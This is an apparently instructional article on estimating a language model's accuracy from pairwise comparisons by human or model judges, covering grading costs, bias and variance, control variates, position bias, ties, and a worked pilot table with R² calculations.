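# Using pairwise preference judgments to estimate how often a model's answers are correct

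## Correct answers, preferred answers and the cost of each

The accuracy of a language model is the probability that it correctly answers a question drawn from a specified population. Evaluators usually estimate it by asking the model a sample of questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and calculating the fraction marked right. In a pairwise preference judgment, a person or another model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. These judgments often cost much less than marking answers right or wrong, and in 2026 several research groups developed ways to use them to estimate accuracy or rank models by it.

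Suppose a developer has 1,000 long answers about drug interactions from the model being evaluated, the *target model*, and only a specialist can tell which are right. A *grade* is a trusted verdict, right or wrong, on one answer; many papers call this a "gold label" or "ground-truth label". A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two answers to the same question is better, or more likely correct, and the *judge* is the person or model that makes it. The 1,000 questions are only a sample of the questions the developer cares about, so even grading every answer would leave a little uncertainty about the target model's accuracy.

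The developer can pay for only 50 grades but can afford a comparison for each of the 1,000 questions. In each comparison, a model judge reads the target model's answer next to an *anchor answer* from a fixed reference model and picks one. The problem is to work out what the 1,000 picks add to the 50 grades.

### What a grade costs

The cost of grading depends heavily on whether someone has already written down the right answer, because an evaluator with an answer key can grade cheaply. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six cheap model configurations mark answers to 24 open-ended exam questions against an explicit rubric, giving 3,456 marks in all. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in marks, and differences between the graders explained 0.2%. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained.

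Human marking costs more. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) estimates that two human graders for 1,000 students' oral exams would cost roughly $25,000, or $25 a student. Marking research mathematics is more expensive still. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. In June, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 referees met for two days to grade 39 AI-written solutions, with at least two referees on each. If everyone worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. At that rate, 1,000 solutions would take one mathematician more than six years. Thirty experts met again for two days in October. First Proof (2026) reported that, for that round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked through all ten problems for $36, or $3.60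 a problem.

The June referees also needed a rule for which solutions counted as correct. They sorted solutions into four categories, and a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees found a gap and could not decide how serious it was, the organisers told them to treat the revision as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the fix. Anyone who collects grades on long answers has to set a threshold like this beforehand, because accuracy has no definite value without one.

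Model graders reduce the cost of grading, but their verdicts are not always reliable. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight models do as well as frontier models on pass/fail verdicts for proofs, at 1–10% of the cost. However, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript whose proof GPT-6 Pro had repaired after an earlier error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no problems, but OSVerify, a separate checking system, then found another error that broke the proof. One case doesn't give an error rate, but it is reason enough not to rely on three clean model reviews to grade research-level work.

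### Whether comparing is easier

Comparing two answers can be easier than solving the problem because a judge may only need to find a flaw in one of them. For example, if the candidates for 347 × 286 are 99,242 and 99,243, the judge can pick the correct answer without multiplying: 286 is even, so the product must be even, which rules out 99,243. If the first candidate were 99,244 instead, the judge would pick it by the same check and with the same confidence, even though it is wrong. A sound comparison therefore doesn't establish that the preferred answer is correct.

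Papers assert this advantage more often than they measure it. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a model that fails a hard mathematics problem may still reliably recognise the better of two solutions, and cites earlier work for it. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a citation for a similar point about medicine, that clinicians often find it simpler to say which of two diagnoses is more accurate than to score one.

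*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) reports that three of four weak judges ranked models more accurately by comparing their answers than by marking each answer right or wrong. The weakest judge, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, answered only 4.9% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. When it compared other models' answers, the resulting ranking put 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, where a random ranking would average 50%. When it marked each answer separately, the ranking put 38.2% of pairs in the wrong order. The advantage of comparison disappeared with a strong judge. These results also concern rankings built from thousands of comparisons, so they do not show that any single comparison is reliable.

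There is also evidence that comparing beats scoring when judges assess quality, a looser standard than correctness. In *MENLO* (2025), which tests how native-like a model's writing is in 47 languages, model judges that saw two responses side by side were up to 18 percentage points more accurate at picking the preferred one than judges that scored each response alone. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores shift with the language of the answer, while their choices between answers hold fairly steady. Switching from English to Russian changed the accuracy of those choices by at most seven points for any of eight evaluators. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports 4.5 times less noise in comparisons than in absolute scores, but its comparisons were right only 55–64% of the time, so an evaluator would need many of them.

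Comparing answers is not reliably quick for human judges. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to choose between pieces of work from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour, while an expert needed seven hours on average to do the task. The experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, had evaluators assess AI attempts at freelance projects. Deciding whether a client would accept the work, with a professional's version for reference, took 11.4 minutes, while deciding which of two AI attempts was better took 17.4 minutes. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on acceptance and 56.9% of the time on the comparisons. Part of that gap may exist because most of the work was rejected. The best agent at the time completed 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each rejected 97.5%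 of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. Even so, choosing the better of two failed attempts was slow and evaluators often disagreed, so using comparisons to save on grading would have made no sense there.

People speed up with practice. In *Howzat?* (2024), participants choosing between hints for novice programmers took about 75 seconds on the first pair and about 20 seconds on later ones. They were probably no longer reading most hints in full, though some hints had also become familiar.

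The main saving comes from using models as judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, to judge the GDPval comparisons. In a consistency check with two other models, pairs of judges agreed 72–77% of the time. Models can agree because they share preferences, so this is weak evidence that they are right.

### Bias and variance

Two kinds of error matter when an evaluator decides what to do with pairwise preference judgments. *Bias* is error that remains however much data the evaluator collects. *Variance* measures how much an estimate changes from one random sample to another, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

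If the target model's true accuracy is 60%, grading its answers to 50 randomly chosen questions gives an unbiased estimate, but the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. With 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points.

Suppose the developer instead skips grading and uses comparisons on all 1,000 questions. Assume an ideal judge, who picks the correct answer whenever exactly one of the two is correct (a *discriminative pair*) and otherwise chooses at random. The random choices split evenly, so the target model's win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two models' accuracies. If the anchor model is right 20% of the time, the win rate is 70%. Its standard error is only 1.4 points, but it is ten points higher than the target model's actual accuracy of 60%.

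Mean squared error combines the two kinds of error by adding the variance to the square of the bias. In squared percentage points, the 1,000 comparisons have a mean squared error of 100 + 2 = 102, and the 50 grades have one of 48. Twenty-four grades would have been about as accurate as all the comparisons. Collecting 10,000 comparisons would reduce the error for the comparisons from 102 to just over 100.

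Both kinds of error turn up in published scores. Dong and colleagues' paper on mathematical reasoning gives an example of variance: the AIME 2025 mathematics benchmark has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves a model's score by more than three points. They also collect four accuracy figures for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond: 65.2%, 59.09%, 55.7% and 40.2%. They attribute the differences to random variation in the model's output and the small size of benchmarks, but that explanation seems inadequate. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error would be about 3.5 points even if each evaluator had drawn fresh questions, which is far too small to explain a 25-point spread. The evaluators probably ran the model or read its answers differently, and statistical methods for reducing noise can't correct for that.

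A *control variate* is a way to use a biased measurement without taking on its bias. If the judge preferred the target model's answer on 80% of the 50 graded questions but on 70% of the whole pool, the graded questions evidently happened to suit the target model. The share of correct answers among them is probably too high as well, so the developer should lower the estimate somewhat. The size of the correction depends on how strongly the judge's preferences correlate with correctness. The 70% need not equal any model's accuracy, because a judge that favours the target model inflates both percentages and the correction uses only the gap between them.

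### Three uses of comparisons

The same set of comparisons can be used for three purposes, and evidence that it works well for one does not show that it works well for the others.

*Replacing* grades means estimating accuracy from the comparisons alone. The evaluator must then know how accurate the anchor model is and how the judge behaves on every kind of pair, including pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong, which made up almost 58% of the comparisons that Remeli and Hardt collected. Without that knowledge, the win rate does not determine accuracy. For example, two equally accurate models will split their comparisons evenly whether both are 90% accurate or both are 20% accurate. The exception is when the anchor answer is already known to be good. If the judge may also declare a tie, a verdict of "at least as good as the anchor" is close to a grade. The acceptance verdicts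 of Mazeika and colleagues work this way, with a professional's finished project as the anchor.

*Ranking* models by accuracy requires less than estimating how accurate each one is. The more accurate of two models only has to win more often over the whole set of questions. The judge can make many mistakes, as long as they don't favour particular models. A preference for long answers, for example, would favour a model that wrote longer answers than the rest. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for style and for the judge's preference for its own model family changed their rankings only slightly. Their benchmarks all have definite answers, and it is unknown whether the result holds for open-ended questions. The top-ranked model may also still be bad, because a ranking only compares the models with each other.

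*Adjusting* keeps the grades as the estimate of accuracy and uses comparisons only to cancel some of the sampling noise, as in the control variate example. The evaluator has to choose the graded questions at random and run the same comparison procedure on graded and ungraded questions. If the comparisons don't vary with correctness from one question to the next, they don't reduce the noise, but the judge's bias still does no harm. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. They allow judge scores and comparisons with anchor models to be biased or badly calibrated, and never treat them as substitute labels. Dong and colleagues, in their paper on annotation budgets, show that when the share of true labels becomes negligible, the estimate no longer settles on the right value as data accumulates.

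### Where the methods come from

Paired comparison is much older than language models. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of an item varies at random around a fixed value. If so, how often people prefer one item to another shows how far apart the two values are. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a related model, which gives each competitor a strength and converts differences in strength into probabilities of winning. Arpad Elo's chess ratings use a similar idea. By 2014, researchers were ranking machine translation systems by people's preferences between translations.

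Training AI systems on comparisons became widespread after 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Other groups soon applied the method to language models, first for summaries and then for following instructions in general. Evaluation also came to rely on comparisons. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) lists the main steps: MT-Bench, which was used to study language models as judges and their biases; Chatbot Arena, which ranks models from crowdsourced votes; and AlpacaEval, which drew attention to the influence of answer length. Most of this work aimed to predict what people prefer or to find out how reliable a judge is.

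In 2026, researchers turned to correctness itself. In their February paper on budgets, Dong and colleagues treat a comparison as a middle tier between a free machine guess and an expensive true label, and calculate how much of each to buy. In June, Remeli and Hardt tested whether rankings from comparisons match rankings by accuracy. At that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning, Dong and colleagues presented an adjusting method for small mathematics benchmarks that, unusually, uses the target model itself as the judge. The model compares solutions written by other models, and its choices help to predict whether its own answer is right. Zhang and colleagues followed in August with a version that estimates accuracy separately for subgroups of questions, such as difficulty levels.

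## Choosing which answers to compare and who compares them

An evaluator can learn different things about the target model's accuracy depending on whose answers are compared and who judges them. In the drug-interaction example, a model judge compares the target model's answer with an anchor answer. The evaluator could instead compare two target models, have the target model judge other models' solutions, or ask a judge which of two proposed labels is closer to the truth.

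### Four designs

In the earlier example with an ideal judge, the target model was right 60% of the time and the anchor model 20%, and the target model won 70% of the comparisons. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the target model is right on 77% of the questions it wins and 20% of those it loses. A verdict is therefore useful evidence about whether a single answer is correct, but a poor substitute for grading it.

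The usual measure of that evidence is the *squared correlation* (R²), the share of the variation in correctness that the verdicts explain linearly. Here it is 29%, but it would be 24% with an anchor model as accurate as the target model and 38% with one that is always wrong. The anchor matters fairly little because a correct answer always raises the target model's chance of winning by 50 points, from 50% to 100% if the anchor answer is wrong and from 0% to 50% if it is right. The remaining variation in the verdicts is greatest when the two models win equally often.

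An anchor that is always wrong can be a bad choice in practice. If its answers are obviously bad, the judge may pick the target model's answer every time, right or wrong, and the verdicts are then useless for estimating how often the target model is correct. A judge may also make more mistakes when one model's answer is better than when the other's is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses comparisons in which one answer always comes from the model Alpaca-13B, and measures a judge's agreement with people separately for the pairs where people preferred Alpaca-13B and the pairs where they preferred its opponent. An evaluator who uses an anchor can make the same check with grades in place of people's preferences.

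Comparing two target models directly is a good way to find out which is more accurate, since the win rate depends on the gap between them. The number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 1,000 questions would take 45,000 comparisons, against 10,000 if each model is compared with a shared anchor. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, advise skipping pairs with an obvious winner and comparing items of similar quality. Their advice is mainly for image quality studies, which aim to place items on a scale. It also applies to ranking models, but comparing evenly matched models is slightly worse for predicting whether a particular answer is right, as the anchor example shows.

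The target model can also judge two other models' solutions, as in Dong and colleagues' method for small mathematics benchmarks. These judgments are indirect evidence of the target's accuracy because they don't involve its own answer. A model that can tell a sound solution from a flawed one has probably understood the problem, and so is more likely to have solved it. With an answer key, the evaluator can check the two solutions once and reuse the pair for every target model.

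Models are imperfect judges even of their own work. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) had two small open-weight models score 128 of their own solutions to each problem and submit the one they scored highest. On average, accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct. In a preliminary experiment, using other models as judges reduced the systematic errors. When the target model is the judge, however, the errors it misses may be useful to the evaluator, because a model that overlooks a flaw in someone else's solution may well have made the same mistake itself.

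Finally, a judge can say which of two proposed labels for the same case is closer to the truth. If the labels are numbers, a correct judgment shows which side of their midpoint the true value is on. For example, if the correct dose is closer to 40 mg than to 80 mg, it is below 60 mg, but it could still be 20 mg or 55 mg. If the labels are categories, such as diagnoses, a correct judgment rules out the rejected label but doesn't confirm the other. If the only possible labels are "right" and "wrong", choosing between them is the same as grading.

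Pairs with similar labels may be hard to rank. In a related task, *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 compare pairs on a measured property, such as solubility. The model did little better than chance when the two values were similar, and was right only about 65% of the time even when the values were furthest apart.

### Human and model judges

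A judge needs enough expertise to find the flaw that makes one answer worse than the other, and few people have it. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collects experts' comparisons of AI-written research proposals. In its biology and physics pilots, four experts per field made about 50 comparisons each. At that rate, a developer would need about 20 experts to collect 1,000 comparisons.

Time limits are a simple way to filter human comparisons. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected votes on pairs of AI-built websites and kept only those from users who had spent one to ten minutes trying the sites. Ten minutes would be far too short for the professional work in GDPval, where comparisons took over an hour, so an evaluator should use a pilot to set the limits.

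Evaluators often choose a judge by how often it agrees with people, but raw agreement overstates a judge's reliability because some agreement happens by chance. Two judges who toss coins agree on half of all pairs, so 75% agreement is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges on three benchmarks, using 541,000 judgments. Correcting for chance lowered every judge's agreement by 33–41 percentage points. Some judges also moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a judge's results on one set of questions are weak evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

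It also matters which pairs a judge gets wrong. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that all picked the human's winner 60% of the time. Some made their mistakes evenly across all pairs, and others mostly on pairs with a large gap in quality. The judges' rankings differed greatly in how closely they matched the human ranking.

A judge that can test the answers has an advantage over one that only reads them. Chi and colleagues compared judges that read a website's code with judges that also saw a record of an AI agent using the site. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, agreement with human preferences rose from 65.6% with code alone to 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with the record. GPT 5.6 Luna showed no significant gain. On a separate set of games, the record raised accuracy from 77.0% to 81.6% in checking whether specific requirements worked. Those figures are less impressive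 than they look because 323 of the 412 requirements were broken, so answering "broken" every time would score 78.4%.

For the drug-interaction questions, a model judge that can consult a reference database is probably the best choice for the 1,000 comparisons. The specialists' time is better used for grading answers.

### What to ask, and whether to allow ties

A judge may prefer one answer but think the other is more likely correct. Chi and colleagues point out that an application can look better and still be broken, and they collected separate datasets for preference and correctness. Anyone estimating accuracy should ask the judge which answer is more likely correct and give the judge the same threshold for correctness that the graders use.

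Even when asked the right question, a judge may be swayed by other features of the answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told model judges to consider only whether responses followed the formatting instructions. All the responses did, yet the judges tended to favour versions rewritten to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering.

The strictness of the prompt matters too. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave two judges 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels one answer to each question as better. Switching from a neutral prompt to a strict one reduced how often the judges chose the better answer, from 82.4% to 58.8% for one judge and from 87.3% to 79.4% for the other. In a smaller experiment, a strict prompt stopped one judge from picking winners between equally good answers, which it had done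 in 25.8% of comparisons. But it also cut the judge's success at spotting a small real difference from 94% to 50%, because the judge called those pairs ties.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forcing a choice, mainly because ties complicate the statistical model. But there is a good argument for allowing ties when estimating accuracy. In the anchor example, an ideal judge has to guess on the 44% of pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. If it could declare a tie instead, and the evaluator counted each tie as half a win, R² would rise from 29% to 60%. A correct answer would still be worth half a win on average, but guessing would no longer add random variation.

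In practice, judges may not use the tie option that way. When Tripathi and colleagues had judges compare responses of equal quality, the judges declared ties in only 2–7% of pairs, though they gave both responses the same score 85–93% of the time when scoring them separately. Both judges tested by Usami and colleagues declared ties on all 102 pairs of identical answers with either prompt, but this does not show that a judge will recognise two differently worded answers as equally good.

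Ties between two right answers and ties between two wrong ones have opposite implications for accuracy, so they are worth recording separately. However, a judge that can reliably tell them apart is already grading answers as right or wrong.

### Showing each pair in both orders

Many model judges favour the answer in a particular position. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first answer more than 99% of the time when it saw the same pairs in both orders. In *Ideation Arena*, ten judges gave the same overall verdict in both orders on 70.6–92.5% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so on 45%.

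Position effects are easy to mistake for real preferences. Usami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, presenting each pair in both orders. The model named a winner every time, but on 58 pairs it chose the same position in both orders. Repeating a comparison in the same order would not have exposed this bias. *Reliability without Validity* reports that judges with highly repeatable verdicts often have severe position bias.

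One remedy is to count contradictory verdicts as ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) did this for judges comparing the relevance of search results, and 24–45% of pairs became ties. One judge, Gemma, was right on 50.4% of all pairs, wrong on 5.9% and tied on the rest, so 89.5% of its consistent verdicts were correct. Asking the judges how sure they were would not have helped, because in about three-quarters of the contradictory pairs the judge was more than 95% confident both times.

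Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers removes the advantage of either position but can shrink the better answer's lead. *DIAL* (2026) models the log-odds of a verdict as the quality gap between the answers, plus or minus a position effect that varies by judge. Suppose the gap is 1 and the position effect is 3. The better answer wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second, an average of 55%. Without the position effect, it would win 73% of the time. To avoid this shrinkage, *DIAL* estimates the position effect and removes it. If an evaluator uses comparisons only to adjust an estimate based on grades, the shrinkage makes the comparisons less useful but adds no bias to the estimate.

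### Estimating a judge's error without grades

Disagreement between the two orders can also provide an estimate of the judge's error rate. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, starts from a simple model in which every pair has a true winner and the judge errs with probability ε, independently in each order. The verdicts contradict each other when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

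D = 2ε(1 − ε).

Solving for the error rate gives

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2.

If 18% of pairs get contradictory verdicts, the estimated error rate ε is 10%. Both verdicts are wrong with probability ε², or 1%, and the evaluator cannot detect those errors because the verdicts agree.

Li's own data show how fragile the model is. ChatGPT compared 100 short poems with one another and contradicted itself on 39% of pairs, which by the formula implies an error rate of 27%. Li instead estimated 13%, the error rate that would best reproduce the irregularities in the resulting ranking. But a 13% error rate should produce contradictions on only 23% of pairs, and allowing a different error rate for each order does not explain the difference. The likely explanation is that the judge was close to guessing on similar poems and consistent on the others, which disturbs a ranking less than errors spread evenly.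 It is also unclear how a preference between two poems could be wrong. Three changes to the prompt's wording each altered the disagreement rate by 24–30% of its value on average.

The method misses any error that the judge repeats in both orders. A judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, so its estimated error rate is zero however often the longer answer is wrong. Buvanesh and colleagues split the probability p that a judge ranks an incorrect solution above a correct one into p², the squared bias, and p(1 − p), the variance. Two independent repetitions of the comparison disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so disagreement measures only the variance. In experiments where they knew which solutions were correct, they estimated that bias would make up 91–99% of the ranking error as the judge's computing budget grew.

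The method can also indicate errors where there are none. In Remeli and Hardt's data, almost 58% of pairs had two right answers or two wrong ones. A judge that guessed on these pairs but was always right on the others would contradict itself on 29% of all pairs, and the formula would give it an error rate of 18%. A judge that always chooses the first answer contradicts itself on every pair, and the formula then has no solution because independent errors cannot produce disagreement above 50%.

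*BayesJudge* (2026) uses a richer model that combines several judges and allows for ambiguous pairs and order effects. It assumes that each judge's pattern of errors stays the same throughout the evaluation. Without grades, a mistake that all the judges share would still be hard to detect.

### Comparing answers or scoring them one at a time

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 workers on each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numerical answers or to say which of two items had the larger value. To make the two kinds of answers comparable, they converted the numerical answers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

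| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
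| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster in every task. The times cover the whole task, so they do not show how long each judgment took. The taglines and search results had no true values, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed.

A comparison contains less information than a number, so Shah and colleagues also estimated the underlying values from five randomly chosen workers of each kind, repeating this 100 times. The mean squared error was lower with comparisons than with scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but slightly higher for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Before measuring the error, however, they rescaled both sets of estimates to match the true range. Comparisons alone cannot provide that range, and an evaluator estimating accuracy would not know it without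 grades.

Their theoretical analysis found that the error falls in proportion to the number of judgments with either method, so which method is better depends on how noisy each judgment is. The analysis does not show which is better in real cases, because its upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Their advice to try both methods on a few items with known answers is more useful.

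The results for people may not carry over to language models. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models which of two entities had the larger value on some attribute, and separately asked for each value. The separate values ordered the entities correctly substantially more often than the direct comparisons did. The smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance.

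Comparison can also make a model judge more vulnerable to style. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested comparing responses against scoring them individually, using ordinary responses from MT-Bench and a set of pairs in which the worse response looks good but fails to follow the instruction. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time when comparing and 52.3% when scoring. On the deceptive pairs, it did slightly better when scoring, at 87.8% against 85.9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much better on those pairs when scoring, at 52.4%, than when comparing, at 36.1%, which is well below chance.

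Jeong and colleagues read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong comparisons and found that in 64 of them the judge accurately described the worse response's weaknesses but still chose it. They then had the judge assess each response separately before comparing them. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the deceptive pairs to 54.2% but left GPT-4o's results almost unchanged on both datasets.

Tripathi and colleagues found a similar weakness by rewriting the response that a judge had rejected. The judge switched to the rewritten version in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when it scored each response separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The coarse scale may explain part of this gap, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never switch. The model that did the rewriting may also have improved some of the responses.

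There is also good evidence for comparison. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo's rankings of documents by writing style had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human rankings when it compared the documents, and 0.61 when it rated them one at a time. Buvanesh and colleagues (November 2026) tested judges on mathematics and coding problems with definite answers, so their results are more relevant to accuracy. Judges that scored solutions alone made more systematic errors than judges that saw several together. Groups of four worked well, but groups of eight increased the systematic errors on the coding problems. The judges scored each solution instead of naming a winner, so the benefit came from seeing the solutions side by side.

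An evaluator who already has separate scores can also subtract one from another to see which answer scored higher. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed 480 responses scored by GPT-4.1 nano, which had given 61% of them exactly 0.85. Its scores correlated only moderately with those of GPT-5, the reference judge. But when GPT-4.1 nano scored two responses differently, GPT-5's scores put them in the same order 73.6% of the time. Of 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt, 23 had tied scores, and the two judges' scores gave the same order for 22 of the other 26. GPT-5's scores don't establish which answers are correct, so these figures measure agreement between models, not accuracy.

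### A protocol

1. Choose the design to fit the purpose: an anchor to adjust an estimate based on grades, or direct pairings to rank models. Generate the anchor answers once and keep them fixed.
2. Write down what counts as a correct answer. Instruct the judge to check each answer against that rule separately, then say which is more likely correct. Offer "both right" and "both wrong" as separate options.
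3. Test the procedure on about 100 questions from outside the pool whose correct answers are already known. Run every pair in both orders, and have the same judge score the answers singly. Keep whichever method tracks correctness better. With 100 pairs, a disagreement rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points.
4. Add some pairs of identical answers and some in which one answer is a careful rewording of the other. The judge should call both kinds ties. Even a perfect result on 100 identical pairs only rules out a false-preference rate above about 3%.
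5. Fix the model version, prompt, settings and the code that reads the verdicts. Usami and colleagues treat a change to any of these as a new judge, which needs its own test.
6. Choose the graded subset at random, and have the graders work without seeing the comparisons.
7. Run the comparisons on the whole pool, graded questions included, in both orders. If the judges are people, give the reversed pair to someone else, who will not remember the first verdict.
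8. Save each raw verdict with the order in which the answers appeared, including ties and unreadable outputs. If more than 1% are unreadable, fix the problem and rerun the pool before calculating anything.

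## Testing whether comparisons track correctness

Before relying on 1,000 comparisons, the developer needs to know whether the target model's correct answers win more often than its wrong ones. Questions with known answers from outside the pool can screen out bad judges, but they can't show how informative the comparisons will be for the drug-interaction questions, because that depends partly on how often the target model gets those questions right. The developer should run a pilot study on questions drawn at random from the pool. Specialists grade the target model's answers, judges run the comparisons on the same questions, and the developer tabulates the grades against the comparison results. Because the sample is random, the grades can also count towards the final estimate.

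*PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, used a similar pilot to choose a model to score answers. It sampled at least 10% of the questions in each legal domain, had three legal experts grade every response, and picked the model whose scores correlated best with theirs. Replacing the experts with model graders would be risky. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a model's grades differed substantially from the examining committee's.

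A judge's consistency is no substitute for grades either, partly because, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues, it depends on how close the pairs are.

### The pilot table

Suppose the developer grades 200 answers and gets these results:

| | Target model wins | Target model loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's answer correct | 112 | 28 | 140 |
| Target's answer wrong | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| All | 130 | 70 | 200 |

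The target model's accuracy is 70% and its win rate is 65%. Its correct answers beat the anchor 80% of the time and its wrong answers 30% of the time. Winning answers are correct 86% of the time, and losing answers 40% of the time.

R² summarises the table in one number. Let a be the accuracy, c the share of correct answers that win, e the share of wrong answers that win, and w the win rate:

w = ac + (1 − a)e = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

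If winning had nothing to do with being correct, the target model would be both correct and winning on aw, or 45.5%, of the questions. In fact it is both on ac, or 56%. The difference of 10.5 points is the covariance, and it equals a(1 − a)(c − e). Squaring it and dividing by the variance of correctness, a(1 − a), and the variance of winning, w(1 − w), gives

R² = a(1 − a)(c − e)² / [w(1 − w)] = 0.21 × 0.25 / 0.2275 = 0.23.

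The comparisons explain 23% of the variation in correctness, which is roughly the share of the grading they could save. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra for the win rate when a judge marks answers right or wrong, with c as the judge's sensitivity and 1 − e as its specificity. The verdicts are useless for estimating correctness when c equals e, however high the win rate is.

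### Accuracy on discriminative pairs

Tests of judges often report a different figure, which is how often the judge picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct. The developer can calculate it in the pilot by having the specialists grade the anchor answers too. This doubles the grading, but the anchor's grades can be reused for other target models.

A judge can be perfect on discriminative pairs and still give a modest R². An ideal judge would, on average, produce exactly the pilot table if the anchor were right 40% of the time and its errors were independent of the target model's. A correct answer from the target model wins 80% of the time, because it always wins in the 60% of cases where the anchor is wrong and wins half of the rest by chance. A wrong answer can win only by chance when the anchor is also wrong, so it wins 30% of the time. R² is modest because the judge guesses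 on the 46% of pairs that aren't discriminative, and because the result also depends on the anchor's answer, which varies from question to question.

Real judges make mistakes, which quickly lower R². The gap between c and e is proportional to 2d − 1, where d is the judge's accuracy on discriminative pairs. With the same two models, a judge that is right on 93% of those pairs would give an R² of 17%, and one that is right on 71% would give 4%.

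Having both figures helps the developer choose a remedy. If the judge does badly on discriminative pairs, the developer needs a better judge or prompt. If it does well but R² is still low, the problem is more likely to be the anchor or the handling of ties. In this example, allowing ties and counting each as half a win would double R² to 47%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) allows ties but picks a winner at random when a judge's verdicts in the two orders conflict, which adds back some of the noise.

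### How accuracy and the anchor change R²

The same judge can be informative about one target model and nearly useless for another. The table shows how R² changes with the target model's accuracy if correct answers keep winning 80% of the time and wrong ones 30%. The last two rows use invented win rates for anchors much weaker or stronger than the target model.

| | Accuracy | Correct answers that win | Wrong answers that win | R² |
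|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 70% | 80% | 30% | 23% |
| Very hard questions | 5% | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Medium difficulty | 50% | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| Easy questions | 95% | 80% | 30% | 7% |
| Very easy questions | 99% | 80% | 30% | 2% |
| Much weaker anchor | 70% | 97% | 85% | 5% |
| Much stronger anchor | 70% | 25% | 5% | 5% |

When the target model is almost always right, most of its losing answers are still correct. At 99% accuracy, 97% of them are. Similarly, when the model is almost always wrong, most of its winning answers are wrong.

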